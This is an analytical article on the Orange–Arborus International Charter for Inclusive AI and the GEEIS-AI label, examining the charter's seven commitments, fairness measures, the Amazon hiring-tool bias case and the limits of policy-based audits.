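# Orange, the Arborus Charter for Inclusive AI and the GEEIS-AI label

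## Arborus, Orange and the launch of the charter

The International Charter for Inclusive Artificial Intelligence is a voluntary text of seven commitments against discrimination in AI systems. The French telecom group Orange and Arborus, a French association that promotes gender equality at work, launched it in April 2020. Any organisation can sign it without an audit. In September 2020, Arborus added a label, GEEIS-AI, which an organisation gets only after an outside company has audited its algorithms and AI. Orange was the first company to get the label.

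The charter and the label grew out of older work on how employers treat women. Much carried over from that work, including the auditors and several of the companies involved. Most public information about the charter and the label comes from Arborus, Orange and the auditing firms, so many of the claims below come from the parties themselves.

### Arborus and its fund

Cristina Lunghi founded Arborus in 1995. In a press kit for its 25th anniversary, Arborus (2020) writes that she did so because she realised women did not have the same standing or prospects at work as men. The association mostly campaigned for its first ten years. Lunghi joined working groups on issues such as paternity leave, and Arborus took part in the debates and drafting that led to France's 2001 law on equality at work.

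Lunghi turned to labels in 2003, when she proposed one to Nicole Ameline, then the French minister for equality, to help companies put the equality law into practice. Ameline gave her the job of setting it up, and the label launched in June 2004 with a ceremony at the prime minister's offices. Lunghi then spent 13 years running a club where the labelled companies shared their experiences.

According to Arborus, these companies encouraged it to take the idea abroad. Lunghi says in Arborus' *With the GEEIS label, fight against gender inequality in the workplace* that private companies wanted a tool for steering equality in all their subsidiaries. A French label does little to help a head office monitor its branch in Poland or Egypt. So in 2010 Arborus created the Arborus Endowment Fund to run an international label. An endowment fund is a French legal form for a non-profit body that collects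 private money for a public-interest purpose. The label started as a European-only one called GEES and is now the Gender Equality European and International Standard, or GEEIS. Provigis, a platform that handles suppliers' compliance documents, dates the international version to 2016.

The companies that GEEIS assesses asked for the label, and some of them are members of the fund that runs it. An outside certifier carries out the audit, which provides a check on these ties. For most of the label's history, the certifier has been Bureau Veritas, a large French inspection and certification firm.

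### What GEEIS certified before AI

One of the label's first audits took place in February 2011 at Mobistar (2011), Orange's Belgian subsidiary. The auditors scored the company on six criteria: specific initiatives for gender equality, dialogue with staff representatives on the subject, training for managers and the HR department, efforts to mix the profiles in jobs at all levels, "employee practices", and measures for work-life balance. Mobistar got the maximum of three points for work-life balance, thanks to teleworking and flexible hours. It got two for social dialogue, partly because it published an annual report on equality between men and women.

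Most of these are things a company does or provides. In the same text, Mobistar announced that it wanted women to hold 35% of its jobs, at all levels, by 2015. Mobistar therefore received the label four years before the target date and did not have to meet the target to get it.

Arborus has since described the purpose in much the same way. According to its *GEEIS, the Equality Labeling Process*, the certifier measures the resources a company puts in and checks that its equality policy is spreading through the parent company and the subsidiaries concerned. The auditor visits the site and studies documents. The label lasts four years, with an interim evaluation after two. Bureau Veritas (2018) used similar terms when its own subsidiaries in France, Spain, Italy and Poland received the label after an audit by another firm. Those subsidiaries employed 7,453 people, 33.2% of them women.

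This is a management audit, which checks an organisation's policies, processes and records. Arborus lists pay practices among the criteria and says that the label uses both quantitative and qualitative measures, but the emphasis is on having a plan and carrying it out. In *GEEIS*, a case study for the European Round Table for Industry (ERT), a forum of large companies, Orange reported learning from its own audits that auditors want to see a structured action plan with clear goals. A head office can learn a lot from such an audit about whether a subsidiary takes the subject seriously, but less about whether women there are promoted as often as men.

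Arborus widened the label in March 2017 with GEEIS-Diversity, which covers other grounds of discrimination that a company chooses to include. It then extended the label to AI.

### Orange's ties to Arborus

Orange is a founding member of the endowment fund and was among the first companies to hold the label. Agence Europe's *European professional gender equality label* (2011) lists six companies that received the first trophies on 29 June 2011: Orange, L'Oréal, PSA Peugeot Citroën, Randstad, BNP Personal Finance and General Electric Energy Europe.

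In the charter's preamble, Arborus and Orange describe the group as a holder of the GEEIS label "since 2011 in 17 countries". Orange explained in its case study for ERT that 19 of its entities in 17 countries had obtained certification since 2011, half for gender equality and half for diversity. The figure of 17 is therefore a cumulative total reached over about nine years. Orange now says the audits cover 26 entities in 20 countries.

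In July 2019 Orange signed a worldwide agreement on gender equality with UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Arborus' *The GEEIS equality tool in the Orange Group's global agreement* notes that the agreement names GEEIS as a way to check that the group's policy reaches its subsidiaries. Local action plans under the agreement start from the GEEIS audit results.

Orange was the first signatory of the charter, which it had produced together with a fund it had helped to found. There is nothing improper in that, and Orange never hid it. But its signature is little evidence of how the charter looked to companies with no stake in it.

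### Algorithmic bias and the Amazon case

The charter addresses algorithmic bias, a systematic disadvantage to a group in an automated system's outputs that arises from the system's data, design or use. The best-known example in hiring is a CV-screening tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. Dastin (2018) reported the story for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, based on five anonymous sources who knew the project.

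In 2014, an Amazon team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, began building software to find promising candidates and score them from one to five stars. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. The models learned what to look for from patterns in the CVs Amazon had received over ten years, most of which came from men.

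By 2015 the company had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and downgraded graduates of two all-women's colleges. It gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs that appear more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

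Amazon edited the programs to treat the offending terms neutrally, but the models could still sort candidates in other ways that had the same effect. A verb like "executed" seems unrelated to sex but can act as a proxy for it, and nobody can list all such proxies in advance. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs.

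It is unclear how much harm the tool did. Amazon said that its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at them.

In Dastin's account, nobody at Amazon wrote a rule against women. The models learned the preference from the data, so an inspector would probably have missed it by reading only the project's specifications and not checking the ratings. This is an awkward example for a label that comes from the tradition of management audits, because policies and records may not reveal this kind of fault.

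Lunghi gave this sort of case as a motive. In *Towards an inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence*, an ActuIA interview a year after the launch, she cited Google and Amazon as recent examples of how AI could deepen discrimination or create new forms of it. She didn't give details, but she was speaking about risks in human resources, so she most likely meant Amazon's CV tool.

### The launch in April 2020

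The best-supported launch date for the charter is Tuesday 21 April 2020, given by both Arborus' *Launch of the first international charter for inclusive AI* (2020) and ActuIA. Orange (2020) dated its English press release 28 April and wrote in it that the charter had come out "today", perhaps because the English version followed a week late. A timeline in Arborus' *Build a better future based on gender equality and inclusion* gives 7 September 2020 for the charter, but that is the date of the GEEIS-AI label.

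On the charter's website, Arborus and Orange name Lunghi and Mari-Noëlle Jégo-Laveissière as the two initiators. Jégo-Laveissière was then Orange's deputy chief executive and head of technology and innovation. Cédric O, the French secretary of state for the digital sector, was the patron. Such patronage lends a minister's name to a project but gives the text no legal force.

Two other public figures supported it. Delphine O was the ambassador in charge of a forthcoming UN forum on women's rights. Nicole Ameline was vice-chair of the CEDAW Committee, the UN body that monitors the convention on discrimination against women. As a minister, Ameline had commissioned Lunghi's first label in 2003, and Agence Europe credits her with initiating the 2011 award ceremony.

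The first seven signatories were Orange, the air-filter maker Camfil, the food group Danone, the electricity company EDF, the cosmetics group L'Oréal, the wholesaler Metro and the catering and services company Sodexo. Arborus presented all seven as committed to the GEEIS label, though Metro's French arm said in the 2020 press kit that its audit was still under way. The first signatories therefore already had ties to Arborus. None of them is mainly an AI developer, which is consistent with the charter's preamble, addressed to companies that use AI as well as those that build it.

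### The reasons Orange and Arborus gave

Jégo-Laveissière said at the launch that AI could simplify operations and narrow the digital divide, but that companies had to take care that it did not create new inequalities, particularly between men and women. Lunghi presented the charter as a tool to help companies keep to their existing inclusion policies. A year later she said that, after 26 years of work on equal opportunities, Arborus did not want to see its efforts undone.

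The fullest account of Orange's thinking is an interview it published with Delphine Pouponneau, its head of diversity and inclusion. Part of the reasoning was commercial. Orange was bringing AI into customer relations and finance, was considering using it to help run its network, and expected to recruit heavily in the field. It wanted women to get a share of those jobs and had set a target of 30% women in its technical trades by 2025. Pouponneau cited an estimate by the Canadian company Element AI that only 12% of AI researchers worldwide were women. Public trust was also a consideration. In a survey by the polling firm Ifop, 80% of French respondents recognised that algorithms play a large part in their lives, but more than half admitted not knowing what algorithms are.

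Pouponneau attributed much of the bias in AI to the people who design systems, collect data and write code, and argued that if only white men do this work, the machines will reproduce their view of society. Cédric O similarly cited both poor data and a profession that men still dominate. The Amazon case supports the point about data better than the point about teams, because the ten years of CVs would have been just as male if more women had worked in the Edinburgh office. A more mixed team might have spotted the problem sooner, but Dastin did not report who was on the team.

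Pouponneau also doubted that Europe needed more regulation than the GDPR, its data-protection law, because new rules might slow European companies down against Chinese and American ones. She preferred incentives and education to coercion, along with labels that would let an independent body verify progress. For Orange, a voluntary scheme was therefore partly an alternative to new law. Arborus also cites the competitiveness of European companies as one of its reasons for acting on AI.

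The charter's preamble mentions Orange's part in the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission on AI policy. Orange's member was Jégo-Laveissière. The company dates her membership to 2016, which cannot be right, because the European Commission (2018) called for applications in March 2018 and scheduled the first meeting for that June. Orange now describes the group's work as a foundation of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, so the company helped prepare the kind of legislation that its head of diversity thought unnecessary. Orange's seat in the group shows that it knew the policy debate well, but does not mean that the Commission approved the charter.

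In the preamble, Orange and Arborus described the charter as "an initial step before committing to the international GEEIS-AI label", and Orange promised in its press release that the label would follow within months. Pouponneau said the two organisations were already designing it on the model of the existing GEEIS audit. The first seven companies therefore signed before anyone had decided how auditors would check their commitments.

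## The charter's seven commitments

The charter consists of a short preamble and seven commitments, which take up fewer than 150 words in English. Arborus and Orange offer it in English, as the *International Charter for Inclusive Artificial Intelligence*, and in French, as the *Charte internationale pour une I.A inclusive*. The two versions differ in several places, and no clause gives either one priority. At least one signatory, the consultancy Talan, signed both, on 4 February 2025.

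| No. | What signatories promise | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Promote gender equality and diversity in AI teams | People |
| 2 | Evaluate discrimination that biased data could cause, and react to it | Data |
| 3 | Ensure good data, for the fairest possible systems | Data |
| 4 | Train those who produce AI about stereotypes and bias | People |
| 5 | Make users aware of the risks and encourage them to put checks in specifications | People |
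| 6 | Choose suppliers carefully and keep reassessing them | Suppliers |
| 7 | Verify AI systems and keep adapting processes | Finished systems |

### Teams and data

To keep the first commitment, a signatory could recruit more women as data scientists or, as Orange planned to, retrain employees who want to move into AI jobs. The best evidence would be the share of women at each level of its AI teams, tracked over several years. But "promoting" only requires effort, so a company that ran a recruitment campaign would have kept its promise even if it still had one woman in a team of twenty. The charter has no equivalent of Orange's own target for women in technical jobs.

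The second commitment is about assessing and responding to "all forms of discrimination" that could come from biased or stereotyped data. A signatory could show that it had done both with test results for each group and a record of what it changed afterwards. However, the French text commits signatories only to get organised to do so (*s'organiser pour*), and Orange's English summary has "find ways to assess and respond". A company could meet either wording by putting someone in charge and writing a procedure, before running any tests. In both versions, the company decides which groups to compare, how large a gap requires a response, and whether to withdraw the system or only document the problem.

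The wording also ties discrimination to data, which fits the Amazon case, but bias can also come from the choice of what to measure. For example, software that ranked staff for promotion by uninterrupted years of service would disadvantage women who had taken long parental leave, even if every record were accurate.

Under the third commitment, data should be "unified, consistent, verified, traceable and usable". A company can fairly easily show this with records of where the data came from, error rates and logs of who changed what. But any data manager would want these five qualities, and none of them means that the data represent women and men fairly. Amazon's ten years of CVs could have had all five and still led the models to favour men. The stated aim of the "fairest possible" systems adds little, because the company judges what is possible.

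### Training and specifications

The fourth commitment is to train designers, developers and everyone else who helps to produce AI. It is the easiest to document, because a signatory can show course materials and attendance lists. The company decides the length, content and frequency of the training, so a half-hour online module would meet the commitment. Attendance lists are also poor evidence of whether the training changes how people build systems.

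The fifth commitment extends this training to "users", meaning staff in departments such as human resources, finance and marketing, not the job applicants or customers whom a system assesses. The French term is *prescripteurs*, the people who decide what a system should do or who order it, and the French list also includes product managers and creators of recommendation systems. Orange's Delphine Pouponneau explained that the training reaches beyond technical jobs because everyone in the chain should have the means to detect or report bias.

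These users are supposed to put control points and repeated assessments into specifications, the documents that tell a developer or supplier what to build. A specification for a hiring tool could require the supplier to report the share of women and men the tool selects, before launch and every six months afterwards. This is one of the charter's more concrete ideas, because an outsider could check whether the supplier had complied with such a clause.

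In the French text, signatories promise to add the checks, but in the English text they promise only to encourage users to add them. Orange's English summary follows the French text. If a company's human resources department ignored the encouragement, the company would break only the French version of the promise.

### Suppliers and finished systems

The sixth commitment, on choosing and assessing suppliers, matters a great deal to companies that buy most of their AI. A signatory would question suppliers about bias before signing a contract, write conditions into the contract and check again later. As evidence, it could show the questionnaires, the contract terms and perhaps the names of suppliers it had turned down. The text has no criteria for a careful choice and no interval between assessments.

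This commitment has the most ambitious aim in the charter, which is that the entire AI value chain should be free of discrimination. It is also hard for a buyer to achieve. In their report on a French Senate conference about women and AI, Darcos, Lavarde and colleagues (2024) cite Tanya Perelmuter, co-founder of the Abeona Foundation, which promotes responsible AI. She warned that algorithms developed in the United States were not very transparent and that outsiders could see little of how they had learned. A retailer whose hiring software runs on another company's model may have no way to inspect the training data.

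The retailer can still test the system's output. At the same conference, the economist and mathematician Elyes Jouini pointed out that bias is hard to prove in a human resources director, who makes relatively few hires. An AI system may be as biased as a person, but its bias is easier to demonstrate because anyone with access can ask it to sort 2,000 CVs.

That kind of test would be good evidence for the seventh commitment, which reads in full: "Verifying AI-based solutions and continuously adapting processes." It is the only commitment mainly about finished systems, but it doesn't specify what to verify them for, which could be accuracy, security or discrimination. The rest of the charter suggests discrimination, but a signatory that had only checked for software errors could argue that it had complied. The French version adds that processes should follow the regulations in force, which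 companies have to obey anyway.

The brevity may reflect the sponsors' aims. Pouponneau said the seven commitments responded to three challenges: the place of women in AI jobs, training along the whole chain, and continuous improvement of data quality. She mentioned assessing discrimination as part of the work on data and did not list testing finished systems separately.

### What the charter leaves out

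The charter does not require signatories to use a particular measure of fairness or keep any gap below a threshold. It sets no deadlines, does not require signatories to report their progress to Arborus or the public, and imposes no sanction on those that do nothing. It also has no expiry date, so a signature from 2020 still stands whether or not the company has acted on it.

The commitments are too loose to achieve the charter's purpose, which Arborus (2025) describes as guaranteeing that companies design, deploy and operate AI responsibly and inclusively. A signature shows that somebody with the authority to sign was willing to support that aim publicly. To learn more, an outsider would need evidence of the kind described above, which the company can keep private.

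The lack of a fairness measure matters because reasonable measures can give conflicting results for the same system. In a hypothetical example, a company uses a CV-screening tool on 500 applicants and later has experts judge which of them were qualified for the job.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 300 |
| Shortlisted | 40 (20%) | 90 (30%) |
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 120 |
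| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 36 (60%) | 72 (60%) |
| Unqualified applicants | 140 | 180 |
| Unqualified applicants shortlisted | 4 (3%) | 18 (10%) |

One way to judge the tool is to compare selection rates, the share of each group's applicants that it selects. It selects 20% of women and 30% of men. Dividing the lower rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 20 / 30, or about 0.67. This is well below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment practice. A ratio below that threshold is a sign that a selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage.

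Another way is to look only at qualified applicants. The tool shortlists 60% of the qualified women and 60% of the qualified men, so by this measure it treats them equally. The two results differ mainly because 40% of the men who applied were qualified, compared with 30% of the women.

Neither measure is obviously the right one. A supporter of the tool could say it should not have to make up for a difference among the applicants. A critic could reply that the experts' idea of "qualified" may itself favour men, for instance if they gave credit for job titles that women had less chance of getting. The critic could also point to the last row of the table, which shows that an unqualified man was more than three times as likely to get through as an unqualified woman.

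The charter does not specify which measure counts or how large a gap should prompt action. A signatory could therefore run all these calculations, publish only the most favourable result and still truthfully say that it had evaluated its system.

The four-fifths rule is in doubt in the United States. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations* (2026). In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law, is close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.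 The National Law Review reported that the agency's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. The calculation is just as useful whether or not the guidelines are withdrawn, and a French signatory could adopt 0.8 or any other threshold as its own policy.

### Conditions of signing and the case for a short text

Orange invited any company or organisation to sign through an online platform when it launched the charter. On the charter's home page, Arborus and Orange set no conditions for signing beyond the text itself, such as a minimum size or proof of existing work on bias.

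A signatory's public entry on Arborus' *Who has signed?* page is brief. The entry for French Tech Grand Paris, a network of start-ups, gives the signer's name and role, the date, a website and a short statement in the organisation's own words. The network promises to promote technology that is ethical, accessible and representative of society as a whole. The entry includes no target or description of what the network has done or will do.

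Signing also gives access to a club, which started in December 2021 with 51 signatories as a place for "monitoring, benchmarking and benevolent exchanges", according to Arborus' *Launch of the International Club for Inclusive AI* (2021). "Monitoring" probably means following developments in the field (*veille* in French) rather than checking up on members, since Arborus mentions no checks.

The sponsors see this openness as a strength. Arborus' *With its biased and macho algorithms* describes signing as a "first step" in a process of information, awareness and training, and companies that want an outside check can go on to the GEEIS-AI label. A short text also suits very different organisations. A threshold for hiring tools, for example, would have little relevance to an association that doesn't use them. ActuIA (2021) listed the consulting firm Accenture, the University of Geneva, small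 tech companies and specialist associations among the signatories after one year.

Marine Rabeyrin leads the Women and AI group at the Cercle InterElles, an association of gender-equality networks in technology and industry. Darcos and colleagues report that she told the Senate conference that companies should declare their will to act even if they do not yet know how. A public promise gives them a starting point and may prompt partners and competitors to follow. She was speaking about her own association's charter, but her reasoning applies equally well to the Arborus and Orange charter.

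This is a fair argument for leaving out technical thresholds, especially in 2020, when many companies had barely begun to think about algorithmic bias, but a weaker one for requiring no reporting. Even a small association could publish a paragraph each year on what it had done, which would let readers see which signatories were active.

### Two other French texts

Rabeyrin's association launched a "Women and AI" charter on 4 March 2021, developed with the French arm of the software company SAP, its first signatory (ActuIA, 2021). The charter's seven principles overlap heavily with the commitments Arborus and Orange had published the year before. Both texts cover data, checkpoints, diverse teams and awareness. The newer charter's provisions for an AI governance committee and compliance from the design stage have no direct equivalent in the earlier text, and it has no separate principle on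 suppliers.

The larger difference is in what happens after signing. ActuIA says signatories commit, evaluate themselves, act, and become exemplary, in four steps. For the second step, the Cercle InterElles provides a free grid with which a company rates its own maturity in each of the seven areas. For the third, it offers a toolbox of good practices. Rabeyrin was clear that the grid is not an audit, but it at least gives signatories a shared set of questions. ChannelDrive's *Lenovo joins commitment to gender equitable AI with Cercle InterElles* describes evaluation and adopting best practices as obligations of the charter.

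In 2020 the Laboratoire de l'Égalité, a French association for equality at work, produced the *Pacte pour une intelligence artificielle égalitaire entre les femmes et les hommes* with companies including Renault and Engie. The pact runs to nearly twenty pages and addresses politicians, schools and the media as well as business. It deals only with inequality between women and men, a narrower subject than the Arborus charter's, but its demands are far more specific.

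The association wants organisations to collect data broken down by sex and to check that databases reflect the actual proportions of women and men in the field concerned. Organisations should then compare a system's results for each sex, find the reasons for any differences, and correct the system until its output is "neutral" or non-discriminatory. The association also wants women to make up 50% of strategic AI bodies, such as steering and ethics committees, within three years. Companies should have their managers and technical teams sign the pact, set up a follow-up commission to measure whether the pact is working, and review how AI-assisted decisions affect equality.

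Unlike Arborus and Orange's charter, the pact has a deadline, a numerical target and a clear call to test outputs. Neither document has sanctions, and the pact's supporters only declare their will to act within their own field, so a company that backs it does not commit to every measure.

The pact also does not resolve the disagreement between fairness measures. It suggests that recruitment software should supply 50% women's CVs and 50% men's. In the invented example, the shortlist of 130 would then contain 65 women and 65 men, although only 60 of the women were qualified. The selection rate would be 32.5% for women and 21.7% for men. The impact ratio would again be 0.67, this time to the disadvantage of men.

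The three organisations treat their texts as compatible. Orange and EDF signed both charters, and the Arborus website reports that the Laboratoire de l'Égalité has also signed the Arborus charter.

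## How the GEEIS-AI label is audited

Charter signatories that want an outside check on their promises can apply for the GEEIS-AI label, which the Arborus fund launched on 7 September 2020, less than five months after the charter. The label extends the GEEIS audit to the algorithms and AI that an employer uses. Arborus' launch press release, *Lancement du premier label international pour une IA inclusive* (2020), describes it as an audit of equal-opportunity policies from the angle of AI.

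Arborus' *Launch of the 1st international label for Inclusive AI* states a more ambitious aim: to verify that there is "no bias that could lead to discrimination" when companies create and use AI for human resources. A review of policies can make bias less likely, but it can't establish that there is none. Much of the uncertainty about the label comes from this difference between its stated aim and the description of its audit.

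It is also unclear how GEEIS-AI relates to the older labels. Arborus presents it as an analysis that a company can add to the GEEIS audit, but Arborus' *AI GEEIS a strategic issue at the HR Circle of Excellence* (2021) calls it the "new version" of GEEIS. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland, the second certifier, lists it in *Advancing Gender Equality Through ESG Governance* as the last of three levels, after GEEIS and GEEIS-Diversity. That could mean that a company has to pass the first two levels before it can get the third, but neither organisation states this as a rule. Orange already had entities with both older labels, so its case doesn't show whether they are required.

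### From quote to award

Arborus' *GEEIS, the Equality Labeling Process, diversity, inclusion* sets out five steps. A company asks Bureau Veritas or TÜV Rheinland for a quote, then signs a contract with the certifier it chooses. Joining the Arborus fund at this point is optional. The company then prepares for the audit using the GEEIS framework. Finally, the certifier audits the company on paper and on site, and follows up for two years.

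To pass, a company needs "steering, training and communication tools" for equal opportunities. Bureau Veritas' *Gender Equality* says the certifier also considers whether human resources policies are equitable and whether the company respects equality laws.

These descriptions cover GEEIS and GEEIS-Diversity. Arborus gives no separate procedure for GEEIS-AI, but an auditor using the same approach would probably ask for a list of the AI tools in use, the rules for buying them, training records and the results of any tests the company had run. The auditor might then interview recruiters about how they use the tools.

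Neither Arborus nor TÜV Rheinland says how long the GEEIS-AI label lasts. GEEIS and GEEIS-Diversity last four years, with an evaluation halfway, and the same cycle probably applies to GEEIS-AI because it is an extension of the same audit. However, Arborus ends its list of steps with "renewal after 2 years", which may just be a loose way of referring to the interim evaluation.

The checks are two years apart, which is a long time for software. An employer could replace its hiring tool in that time, or the supplier could retrain the model several times, and the label would remain valid. If Orange's label ran for four years from December 2020, its only interim evaluation would have come at about the time ChatGPT was released. The older European label, GEES, required an audit every 18 months, according to Provigis, so the checks have become less frequent.

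Arborus and Bureau Veritas launched a revised framework, GEEIS V9, in January 2024. Its new elements are a link to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the company's impact on its "eco-system", which presumably means suppliers, customers and other partners. Orange piloted it along with L'Oréal, the electrical equipment maker Legrand and the fashion group Inditex, all of which already used GEEIS.

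Neither new element concerns AI testing. Arborus explained in *Launch of the new GEEIS reference system* (2024) that the new elements take GEEIS beyond "the verification of equality, inclusion and inclusive AI policies". This suggests that auditors had mainly been verifying policies, for AI as well as for equality. Arborus has since announced that GEEIS also incorporates the EU directive on pay transparency. Companies that got the label in 2020 therefore passed a different audit from the current one.

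### The unpublished criteria

Arborus mentions "a series of criteria" for its labels, but it does not appear to have published the criteria, scoring system or pass mark for GEEIS-AI. Applicants presumably see at least the criteria, because they use the framework to prepare for the audit. Outsiders have only general descriptions. More is public about the 2011 audit of Mobistar, including its six criteria and some of the scores.

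Without the criteria, an outsider can't tell whether auditors examine every AI system a company uses or only a few that the company picks. An outsider also can't tell whether the company has to compare results for women and men, or what happens if the comparison shows a large gap, so two label holders could have done very different amounts of work.

The pass mark matters as much as the criteria. Suppose GEEIS-AI had six criteria worth up to three points each, like Mobistar's audit, and a company needed 12 of the 18 points to pass. The company could get full marks on four criteria, such as training and recruitment of women, and pass with no points for checking its algorithms. Requiring a minimum score on every criterion would prevent this. Arborus may have such a rule, but the public can't check.

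Arborus could publish a summary of the criteria and the minimum standard without revealing the details of its scoring grid. If the full grid were public, companies might prepare for it and neglect anything it left out, and a competitor could copy it.

The omission could matter to public buyers, who sometimes ask bidders for a label as evidence that they meet a requirement. According to *Use of labels/certifications*, guidance from the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, such a label must meet minimum transparency standards, rest on objective criteria and be open to every operator that meets them. Companies of any size in any country can apply for GEEIS, so openness is probably not a problem. But a buyer would have to ask Arborus for the GEEIS-AI criteria to judge whether they were objective.

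### Human resources or all of a company's AI

When the label launched in 2020, it was a tool for human resources (HR) departments. Laurent Croguennec, who ran Bureau Veritas's certification business in France, said that GEEIS was developing in response to the rapid digitisation of HR processes. Muriel Garnier of the Laboratoire de l'Égalité welcomed it as a way for HR directors to take concrete action.

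Arborus now promises on its labelling page that the label ensures AI is inclusive "across the entire value chain". The launch announcement also referred to the value chain, meaning the stages in the life of an HR system, from its creation to its use. The current wording sounds much broader, but the two descriptions are compatible if "entire" refers to those stages and not to every kind of AI in the company.

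Orange's description is harder to reconcile with a narrow scope. When it announced the label, Orange mentioned algorithms in recruitment, customer relations, content recommendation, banking and insurance, and said that the GEEIS-AI framework applied "in particular" to human resources. A reader could easily conclude that the auditors had also looked at how Orange's algorithms treat its customers.

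The clearest statement of the label's scope is in Arborus' *Strategy meeting on IA Labels in France*, an undated note about a meeting on AI labels at the French economy ministry. It places GEEIS-AI within "a specific HR perimeter". It is therefore safer to read the label as covering only AI used in human resources. Customers can't be sure that it covers whether a telecom company's credit checks or discount offers disadvantage women. Even within human resources, the public can't tell which uses an audit has to include. This matters because software that plans shifts or suggests pay rises can also disadvantage women.

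### Orange's audit

Orange (2020) announced its label on 9 December 2020, and Arborus posted the news two days later. However, in Science&You's *3 Questions to Sabine Martin, Orange Regional Director for Lorraine* (2021), an interview for a science outreach event, Martin dated the certification to September 2020. Martin may have confused it with the launch of the label. Bureau Veritas may also have finished its work in September and Orange waited to announce the result, but then the auditors must have either finished within about three weeks of the launch or started before it. December is the better-supported date for the announcement, and the date of the audit is unknown.

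Bureau Veritas assessed Orange's actions in designing, developing and using inclusive AI to promote diversity and avoid the risk of discrimination. Orange said the framework helps raise awareness among everyone involved in producing AI. Arborus' *Orange 1st company to obtain the GEEIS-AI label* notes that Orange brought a wide range of skills and expertise to the audit. This may well have been useful, because an audit can make recruiters, data scientists and lawyers discuss a problem that each had left to the others.

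Orange's announcement that it had passed the audit contains no score, no list of the systems or subsidiaries the auditors examined, no test results and no audit report. It also leaves open whether the auditors found any problems that Orange had to correct.

The French and English versions of the announcement also differ on bias. In the French version, Orange considers it essential that potential discriminatory biases are *identifiés et maîtrisés* (identified and kept under control), while the English version has "identified and eliminated". The French version is more realistic, because a company can monitor and reduce bias but can rarely show that it has removed all of it. Both versions present this as a goal, not as a finding by the auditors.

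In March 2021, three months after the announcement, Orange set up a Data and AI Ethics Council, an advisory body of 11 outside experts chaired by the company's chief executive, Stéphane Richard. An auditor could easily confirm that the council exists and read its minutes, but would have to examine the results of Orange's algorithms to determine how they treat women and men.

### Checking policies and testing results

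A management audit can miss bias that a test of outputs might reveal. Suppose an employer uses software to score applicants out of 100 and interviews those who get at least 70. A management auditor would ask who approved the software, whether recruiters have had training on bias and whether the contract obliges the supplier to check for it. The employer could have good answers to all these questions even if the software marked women down, as Amazon's CV tool did.

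A tester could take 1,000 CVs and make two versions of each, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, changing other direct signs of sex to match. If 300 of the men's versions and 240 of the women's reached a score of 70, the selection rates would be 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio would be 0.8. Differences in qualifications could not explain the gap, because the two CVs in each pair are otherwise identical.

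This test would still miss some kinds of bias. If the software favoured a verb that men use more often, the verb would appear in both versions and raise both scores equally. The tester would also need to compare the results for real female and male applicants and investigate any gap.

Test results apply only to the version of the software that the tester used. A management audit can show whether the employer repeats its tests after every update and has someone with the power to withdraw a faulty tool. A strong label would require both good procedures and test results, because procedures alone don't show that the software is fair, and one good test result from two years ago isn't much better.

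Bureau Veritas now sells an AI audit that combines document review with direct testing. It announced the service in April 2026 to help companies in Europe prepare for the EU's AI Act (Bureau Veritas, 2026). It developed the audit with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, whose software automates both parts. Bureau Veritas expects the automation to cut an audit from several weeks to a few days.

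| | GEEIS-AI | Bureau Veritas's AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | September 2020 | April 2026 |
| Main subject | Equality policy and AI in human resources | AI systems and how a company governs them |
| Stated methods | Document study and site visit (as for GEEIS) | Document review, site visit and direct testing |
| Place of discrimination | The main subject | Part of one of eight areas, fairness |
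| Result | A label | A report on the company's AI maturity |

Bureau Veritas' newer service, the *Responsible AI Assessment*, is not a ready-made test for discrimination either. Under fairness, it covers whether the company manages the risks of discrimination and unintended bias "appropriately", which an auditor could judge from documents. For the testing stage, Bureau Veritas gives robustness, transparency, explainability and AI behaviour as examples. It does not list fairness, though fairness might come under behaviour.

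The Bureau Veritas fact sheet *Turn EU AI Compliance into a Competitive Advantage* describes the direct testing as automated validation of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The testing might therefore not cover a conventional program that ranks CVs. Bureau Veritas also says that the assessment does not replace certification, although in the fact sheet the company promises clients a "third-party certification report".

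GEEIS-AI is most likely a management audit. When Bureau Veritas includes direct testing in an audit, it advertises the testing and makes it a separate stage. Neither Arborus nor the certifiers mention such a stage for GEEIS-AI, and at the launch Croguennec described the auditors as experts in HR subjects, not in software. The auditors may well read the results of a company's own tests, but there is no public evidence that they run tests themselves or refuse the label to a company that has run none.

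### How independent the audits are

The main safeguard is the use of outside certifiers. These are large firms that work in many other fields and would risk their reputations by approving companies carelessly. Croguennec called the evaluation "recognised and independent". Companies are also not formally required to support Arborus by joining the fund before they can get the label.

Orange has unusually close ties to the label. It is a founding member of the fund that owns it, helped to design it, became its first holder and later piloted the revised framework. A label's owner has good reason to try out a new framework with companies that know the old one, but the companies that take the audit then also help to shape it, and they have little reason to ask for a test they might fail. There is no sign that Bureau Veritas treated Orange leniently, but its independence as auditor doesn't make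 the criteria stricter.

The certifiers have their own ties to Arborus. Bureau Veritas launched GEEIS-AI jointly with the fund and has held the GEEIS label itself. It said that "an independent third party" had audited it but did not name the firm, so readers have to take its word that it did not audit itself.

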